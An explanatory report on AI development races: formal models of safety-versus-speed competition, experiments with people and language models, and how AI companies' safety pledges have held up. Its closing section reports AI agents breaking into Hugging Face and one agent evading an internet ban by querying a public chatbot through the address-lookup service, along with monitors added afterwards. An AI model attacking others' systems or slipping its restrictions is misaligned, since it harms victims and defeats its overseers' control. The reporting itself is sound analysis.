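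Both patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is unlikely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five. When skill matters little and enmity is moderate, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities. With μ and e both at 0.5, two teams face a 78 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's.

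The percentages depend on the arbitrary scale for capability and safety, so they are not forecasts.

### When unsafe speed pays

Han and colleagues modelled a race of many rounds towards one large prize. A safe team needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe team works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic version, the setback harms only the unsafe team.

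The teams in these models belong to a large population and tend to copy whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread. They do not calculate the best reply to a rival.

Suppose the prize is worth an average of 100 per round to a team that takes the full W rounds to win it alone, and that earnings along the way are small enough to ignore. Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 each. A safe team facing an unsafe one gets nothing, because its rival finishes first. The unsafe team gets 100s(1 − p), because it wins sooner but may lose everything. Two unsafe teams each get half of that.

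Both teams do better if both are safe when 50 is more than 50s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

The right-hand side is the share of time a team saves by being unsafe. At s = 1.5 this is a third, so safety is better for both teams if the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent.

Safety may still fail to spread. In this kind of model, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against one of each, a safe team gets 50 + 0, while an unsafe team gets 100s(1 − p) + 50s(1 − p). Safety therefore spreads when 50 is more than 150s(1 − p), or

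p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 this is 78 per cent. The table shows the average payoffs at four levels of risk.

| s = 1.5 | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Safe team facing an unsafe one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe team facing a safe one | 120 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| Both teams unsafe | 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Better for both teams | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
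| More likely to spread | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

Han and his co-authors called the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone. Above it is the compliance zone, where safe development spreads without regulation. Below it is the innovation zone, where unsafe development spreads and is better for both teams.

Within the dilemma zone, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma at 50 per cent and a stag hunt above 67 per cent, because an unsafe team facing a safe one then gets less than the 50 it would get by being safe too. Unsafe development still spreads at levels up to 78 per cent because a safe team loses so much when it meets an unsafe one.

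The upper limit depends on the harsh assumption that a safe team does not get the prize even if its unsafe rival suffers a setback. If the safe team could finish the race and collect the prize, the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 would end at about 54 per cent instead of 78. Adding competitors raises the limit because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that beats the rest. With five teams, the zone runs from 33 to 94 per cent.

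In the innovation zone, a rule that forced every team to be safe would lower what Han and colleagues called social welfare. They warned regulators to find out which zone a race is in before acting. But they measured welfare as the average payoff of the racers, which leaves out everyone else. When p is 20 per cent, two unsafe teams get 120 between them and two safe teams get 100. If the setbacks do more than 20 worth of harm to outsiders on average, the rule would make society better off.

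They also tried a version in which an unsafe team's setback costs its safe rival some or all of its earnings. This does not move the zones in short races, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. This version still leaves out harm to the public, and a setback never costs a team more than it has earned, so it does not represent the kind of catastrophe that worries many AI researchers.

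In long races, by contrast, the prize is so far off that the earnings from each round matter more. In the paper's main example, two teams share 4 in each round and safety costs each of them 1. If nobody catches unsafe teams, unsafe development is better for both teams when p is below 50 per cent. But teams that play Tit for Tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, tend to displace unsafe ones once p is above 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, teams are more careful than is good for them, and the paper recommends encouraging risk. If safe rivals also lose everything in a setback, the lower threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent, which closes the gap, and unsafe development spreads more widely than when only the unsafe team loses.

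### Unequal developers

In the basic model, any team is equally likely to meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same race on networks, where each developer competes only with its neighbours and may copy them. The results barely changed on a grid where every developer had four neighbours. When a few developers had many links and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in the dilemma zone of a short race, but did not disappear.

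When Cimpeanu and colleagues made a few well-connected developers permanently safe, many others became safe too. In long races, one such developer in a thousand was usually enough if it had the most links, even where risk-taking would have been better for the developers.

These results give some support to Dario Amodei's idea of a race to the top, in which a careful company that succeeds influences its competitors. But the well-connected developers were influential largely because they earned money from many races at once, which led others to copy them. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results were much like those on the grid. The few companies at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, which makes them more like the teams in the basic model. The network results may apply better to the hundreds of smaller developers around them.

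### Luck and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves no room for luck, since the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption in a model of two states building a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

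where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60 per cent of the time when m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, the result in the older model.

The danger generally grows with m. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals have less reason to cut it.

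Luck also affects whether openness makes the race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart take more precautions and those that are close together take fewer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes the race safer overall unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead usually wins. In one of their simulations, secrecy is safer when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

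The researchers illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to catch up. By the time they learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, they had 40. The researchers illustrated the danger of openness with the first Soviet satellite, launched in 1957, a public success that started a close race. These cases show how the model might apply, but they do not test it, because the researchers chose each case to illustrate one combination of how open the rivals were and how close the race was.

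The results suggest that, in a close and decisive race, inspectors could tempt AI companies to cut safety by telling them exactly how far their rivals have got. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether a company has kept to its restrictions. However, Armstrong and his co-authors noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors mostly assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states became less careful, because each state's own caution then removed only part of the risk it faced. This version fits AI better, since companies train and release many models before anyone wins. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

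### Which rivals are the most dangerous

A large lead usually makes the leader safer in these models, but the laggard can also be a danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn more about a technology over time. At any point a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

Two states that are level can often compete with the weaker, safer version. A state that is behind may have nothing to compete with except its newest and least understood version. If it has a reasonable chance of winning and strongly objects to losing, it takes the gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. A less hostile or less capable laggard waits instead, and the danger rises if it catches up. (People taking part in an idealised race also chose the unsafe option more readily when they were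 behind, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports.)

This complicates the argument for limits on chip exports. A limit that forces a rival out could make the race safer, but one that leaves the rival slightly behind could turn it into the desperate laggard in the model. Stafford and colleagues cautioned against using their results to justify widening or narrowing the gap between rivals, and thought reducing hostility might work better.

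They also found that safety research can increase the total danger by leading states to deploy a version they had thought too risky. Similarly, in the earlier example, new research turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements make the race safer.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who can each make their technology stronger by loosening the restrictions on it. If any developer loosens them past an unknown point, a catastrophe strikes all of them. The danger therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Any developer that is more careful gives up strength without making the world safer, so all of them loosen their restrictions to the same level. Whether a safer level can last depends only on the developer that most wants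 to win, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further.

Developers may remain at the most dangerous level even if a safer one would also be stable, because once one of them has dropped all its restrictions, none of the others can reduce the danger alone. If a small advantage improves a developer's chance of winning enough, no safer level is stable, even when every developer fears a catastrophe far more than it wants to win.

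Polborn also found that a race between two developers is usually the most dangerous. In the simplest version of his model, a developer that makes its technology 1 per cent stronger improves its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, 0.16 points against four and 0.09 points against nine. The gain from recklessness shrinks as more developers join, while a catastrophe remains almost as bad. This result holds when a developer would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning. It also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing developers, because a single more reckless newcomer could stop a safer level from lasting.

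A later model that Polborn co-developed suggests the opposite. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), competing companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the danger is greater when artificial general intelligence arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though success would leave them worse off on average.

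Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concluded that consolidation, limits on resources, or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some circumstances. In their model, consolidation would make a race safer, but it would also concentrate AI in fewer companies, as opponents of an "AI cartel" fear.

### Where the models agree

The models disagree about most of the changes that a government might try to bring about.

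| Change | Makes the race more dangerous | Makes it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Winning matters more to the racers | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues; Polborn | None of these models |
| A small advantage is more likely to decide the race | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues, in most cases; Polborn | None of these models |
| More competitors join | Armstrong and colleagues, in most cases; Han and colleagues, in short races; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if total resources stay the same | Polborn, if the prize is small compared with the loss |
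| Rivals learn each other's capabilities | Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is high; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if the race is very decisive | Armstrong and colleagues, if skill and enmity are low; Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck matters more |
| A laggard catches up | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues, if enmity is moderate | Stafford and colleagues, if the laggard is capable and enmity is high |

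The findings in the first two rows are the most reliable because they hold under very different assumptions about luck, secrecy and the source of the danger. They support measures that make losing less damaging, such as sharing the benefits of AI with companies or countries that finish second. Merging companies or publishing their capabilities is riskier, because either could make the race more dangerous if the government has misjudged what kind of race it is.

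Nobody has measured the quantities these results depend on. The papers use illustrative values for enmity, decisiveness and the risk of a setback, and small changes to them can reverse the advice. If skipping tests let a company finish a six-month project one month early, s would be 1.2 and the two-team dilemma zone would run from 17 to 72 per cent. The racers themselves would then lose from compulsory testing at a 10 per cent risk of a setback but gain from it at 20 per cent. In surveys, many AI researchers have put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, but this does not settle the matter because they were estimating the risk of harm to humanity, not of one company losing its earnings.

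The speed gained by skipping safety work is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. Companies could publish how many weeks their safety tests add to each release, although that figure would not count the staff and computing power that the tests divert from the next model.

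## How people and AI models play the race in experiments

Formal models show what developers would do if they followed their incentives in a particular way. Researchers can also give those incentives to real people and see what they choose. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who had earlier helped build a theoretical model of safe and unsafe teams, did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and their main analysis covers 338 players.

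Each player ran an imaginary technology company and raced against one other player. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

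A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out the prize and everything else earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and a third of that for one who had played it in a third of the rounds. Tied players also faced this risk, but losers did not.

### What each choice was worth

The table gives one player's average payoff in a race of nine rounds.

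| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Plays Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always plays Safe, rival Unsafe once | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Each plays Unsafe once, in different rounds | 59.3 | 56 | 54 |
| Always plays Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

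Two players who always play Safe each earn 9 points along the way and split the 100-point prize, which gives them 59 each. If one plays a single Unsafe round, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. It earns 8 points from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and 100 for winning, a total of 110.4. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, its chance of a setback is a ninth of that, about 7 per cent, which lowers its average payoff to about 103. The rival gets 8.6.

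The rival can catch up by playing one Unsafe round of its own, which leaves both players with 56. But either can then pull ahead again the same way. If both play Unsafe throughout, each gets 27.2, less than half what they would get if both stayed Safe. The biggest temptation is to cheat just enough to win, because playing Unsafe in every round against a Safe rival earns only 48.6.

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, constant Unsafe play gives each player 61.2, slightly more than 59. Racing leaves the players worse off as a group only when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent. These payoffs leave out harm to anyone else. If both play Unsafe throughout at 10 per cent, they gain 4.4 points between them and cause an average of 0.2 setbacks. Society as a whole would lose if each setback did outsiders more than 22 points of harm.

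### How people played

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to affect how often they played Unsafe. But people played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

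Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 per cent risk later. Its members played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent risk, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference. Playing Unsafe more often was also reasonable at a 10 per cent risk, because both players gained from it.

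After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, after a rival played Unsafe, the odds that a person would play Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of about 0.61). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that would raise the chance of playing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent.

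The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move. A simpler analysis, which assumed that a player's position had the same effect in every situation, showed no clear effect.

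Position is also hard to interpret because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so someone in front has often been reckless already and may just be carrying on. Under the rules, a player who is certain to lose faces no setback and earns 1.4 points more per round by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, losing can be better than winning. If one player always plays Unsafe and the other starts Safe and then copies, the loser finishes half a step behind but averages 16.6 points, while the winner averages 11.8. Some players who were behind may therefore have been responding sensibly to the scoring, with no special fear of losing.

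Patterns that researchers find by searching their data need a fresh test, because some appear by luck. Someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, even if none is real. In the fullest analysis, the tendency to follow a rival is unlikely to be pure luck. But in the type of analysis that Domingos and Han had registered in advance, the odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers could register this prediction before running a new experiment that matches people with a computer that plays Unsafe at random. That would show whether a rival's Unsafe move causes people to copy it.

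Older experiments make the pattern more believable. Domingos and Han note that people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often use copying strategies like Tit for Tat. They also review contest experiments, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. These effects varied with the contest's rules and whether people had won or lost before.

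Talking helped people to show restraint in the experiments that Elinor Ostrom reviewed. The players in Domingos and Han's AI race could not talk to each other, and they might have raced more safely if they could. We can therefore learn little from the results about how well developers would keep to a restriction they had discussed.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026 by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested seven language models racing in pairs under the same rules. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's share was 54 per cent, close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

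The AI models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table compares five of them with people and with the predictions of a model in which successful strategies spread through a population.

| Share of Unsafe moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from the second round on) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
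| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither the people nor these five models came close to the sharp drop in Unsafe play that the theory predicted at high risk. Domingos and Han could bring the theory closer to human behaviour only by assuming that people's choices are highly random. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is the better policy for two players who make the same choices.

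Similar averages could hide different behaviour. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it was of little use for predicting GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more than most of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns, they found human players in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. (Their finding that people followed their rivals is not a replication, because it comes from the same human data.)

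A model can choose a move without understanding the game. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and could always look up the payoff for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent.

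The model's choices also changed with the wording. When told the usual story about a technology race, it never played Unsafe at any level of risk. Under other stories with identical rules, it played Unsafe up to about a third of the time. The researchers also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story then affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe. A company that bases decisions on such simulations could get a different answer by rewording the question.

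Instructions had an even larger effect. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the executive they were playing, at one of six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe moves by between 50 and 98 percentage points. In people, measured risk attitude had made almost no difference. The comparison is uneven, because the models were told how to behave while the people only revealed a preference beforehand. Still, the result suggests that if companies let AI agents make such choices, a single sentence in the agents' instructions could strongly affect what they choose.

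The models did not play Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players rose from three to five. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Only these two models took part, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players, so this is a weak test of the theories about adding competitors.

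### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes choices that company leaders face but that games with only two options leave out, such as whether to sign an agreement, spy on a rival or ask a government for help. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort without seeing one another's choices, and a facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own way to win, but in some outcomes every team loses.

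In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) described 43 of these games, played between 2020 and 2024. In most games, the companies developed AI faster than the governments could plan for it or regulate it, and the governments' policies tended to react to problems that had already appeared. International agreements came up repeatedly, but so did problems with making them hold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

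These players knew more about AI than Domingos and Han's volunteers. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and four games involved groups from AI companies. Their games suggest that knowing about the danger may not be enough to prevent a race, even when everyone can lose.

The game's design may have encouraged racing, however. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The facilitators decided how safe each advanced AI turned out to be, and their judgements varied somewhat between games. The findings also rest largely on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the article. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games.

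### From volunteers to company boards

A player on Prolific spends about 20 minutes on the task and risks a bonus of a few pounds. A company's board may have billions of pounds at stake, and it can take weeks to decide, with advice from engineers and lawyers. It will also face the same rivals again, and its choices will affect its reputation. Some of these differences should make a board more careful, but pressure from investors could make it less so. The share of moves that were Unsafe, 56 per cent, therefore cannot be used to predict how often companies would skip their safety tests.

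The volunteers are better evidence about whether a race requires unusually reckless or greedy people. They had no investors to satisfy and no history with their rivals, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time when mutual restraint would have earned them more. Ordinary people can evidently produce a dangerous race when the rules reward it. This doesn't establish whether executives would behave the same way, but their companies' records can help answer that.

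Experiments can also compare remedies. If players chose much more safely when they could inspect each other's choices or make binding promises, companies would have some reason to try the same measures, even if the size of the effect differed outside the experiment. Domingos and Han called for such tests, including tests of monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown. They also recommended reducing competitive pressure, but their experiment could not test this because all the players faced the same competition. Researchers could test it directly by giving some pairs a smaller prize for winning, or a larger share for coming second, and checking whether they raced less.

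## How AI companies' safety promises have held up under competition

AI companies' public promises since 2023 are a better test of how executives behave than experiments are. A volunteer who plays safe in an experiment gives up a pound or two at most, but some of the companies' promises later became expensive to keep. Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. Each set of protections was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It amounted to a promise to pause, because Anthropic would not train or release a model if it could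 not provide the protections the model needed.

Anthropic's safety promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the broader exception in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. That version otherwise retained the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

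Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists several other past changes that made compliance easier. In 2024 the company doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time. It said, for instance, that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It also added some requirements, including a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research.

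Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not have helped anyone.

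Anthropic added that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. It withdrew the promise because it expected to face that choice, as a player in the prisoner's dilemma might if they feared the sucker's payoff more than the results of mutual carelessness.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competition. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, and these results didn't prove that they were a serious threat. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also might be unable to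 meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These problems explain why Anthropic expected to reach a point where it could not provide the required safeguards, but not why it would carry on after that, when its old policy required it to stop. Anthropic said it rejected that requirement because of competition. Its account supports the view that no developer can slow down alone, though a company that simply wanted more freedom could have given the same account.

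Critics called the change a broken promise. Anthropic replied that it had always described the policy as a living document. It said it could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but thought an open change was more honest. That is a fair defence against the charge of deceit, but a weaker one against the complaint that a promise to stop is worth little if the company can withdraw it before it has to stop. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told Time he worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

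The parts of the policy that were practical for Anthropic to carry out fared better. The company developed filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and found that it could apply the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such plans. The race to the top that Dario Amodei describes seems to have happened for measures that did not threaten any company's competitive position.

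### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two rows of the table concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
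|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
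| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, where a developer loses most by holding back. The commitment in the top row resembles Plan C, since the company would use its lead to work on safety and stop delaying once the lead was gone.

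The commitment in the middle row is conditional, and as with the five hunters and their stag, one unreliable competitor is enough for the condition to fail. Anthropic must also have strong evidence about every competitor, so a careful rival that kept its methods secret would not count. The company acknowledged that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in.

Anthropic's rules do not stop it from racing, but they make it harder to use competitors as an excuse by requiring it to explain itself publicly. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the danger from AI across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public. When that argument plays a major part in the decision, the company's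 board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the report.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. It presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said the company's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

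Such clauses are sensible in a stag hunt, but they also allow carelessness to spread. If a new company released a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI could respond by relaxing its own requirements a little. Google DeepMind would then have two examples of others doing less, and Anthropic could no longer count on every competitor having strong safety measures. All of the companies with such clauses would be less careful than before, even though each had kept its word. OpenAI's four conditions make this less likely because they don't let it simply match the most reckless developer.

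Outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies keep even their simpler promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had obtained from AI developers, starting in 2023. They wrote a detailed marking scheme for each commitment and awarded points for what the companies had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models from theft, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

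A low score could mean that a company had broken its promise or only that it had published no evidence of keeping it. Companies have good reason to hide their defences from thieves, which may explain some of the zeros. But rivals have little more reason to trust a company that keeps its precautions secret than one that has taken none. The study also can't show whether competition caused companies to neglect their promises, because they might have done so out of indifference or lack of money.

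### The pledges of autumn 2026

President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amodei wrote that the accord recommended industry-wide measures similar to his earlier promise to admit outside evaluators. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

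The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

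Both pledges are too recent to have a record, and neither would severely test whether companies keep their promises under competition. A signatory to the Paris Call can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so the pledge need never put it at a disadvantage to Google or Meta. Such pledges can still build trust in a stag hunt, but they are less reassuring without two large American developers and China, because companies mostly fear the rivals that have promised nothing.

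### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for a pledge. After it discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

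Some of the costs will continue after the pause ends. OpenAI now uses automated monitors on its models during this kind of training, and estimates that they add about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work uses. Staff are supposed to stop the work if the monitors report a serious breach and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing for investigating the attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

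OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in early August because the model might be too good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such a concern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra about a month later, even though it had by then given the model its highest rating for cybersecurity risk.

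On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions. It was not allowed to use the internet, but it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up website addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company stopped training its most advanced models again and said it would resume only after confirming the gap was closed and testing the system against further attacks. The escape suggests that the August precautions were inadequate, but OpenAI did accept the delay of stopping training twice in three months.

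Altman presented the slowdown as voluntary restraint. He thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The company also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, although the attack had made them more urgent.

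OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Such pressures normally make companies spend money on safety, but Askell and colleagues feared they were too weak in AI. They were probably strong in this case because both the victim and the company responsible were easy to identify. The pauses therefore show that a developer will stop when continuing is dangerous to itself, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would stop to prevent harm that fell mostly on others.

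TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the decision. The timing counts against that explanation for the first pause, because the Sanders message that TechSpot reproduced is dated 10 August, after OpenAI had paused training in late July and announced the Astra slowdown. Political pressure could still have affected how long the slowdown lasted or how prominently OpenAI described it.

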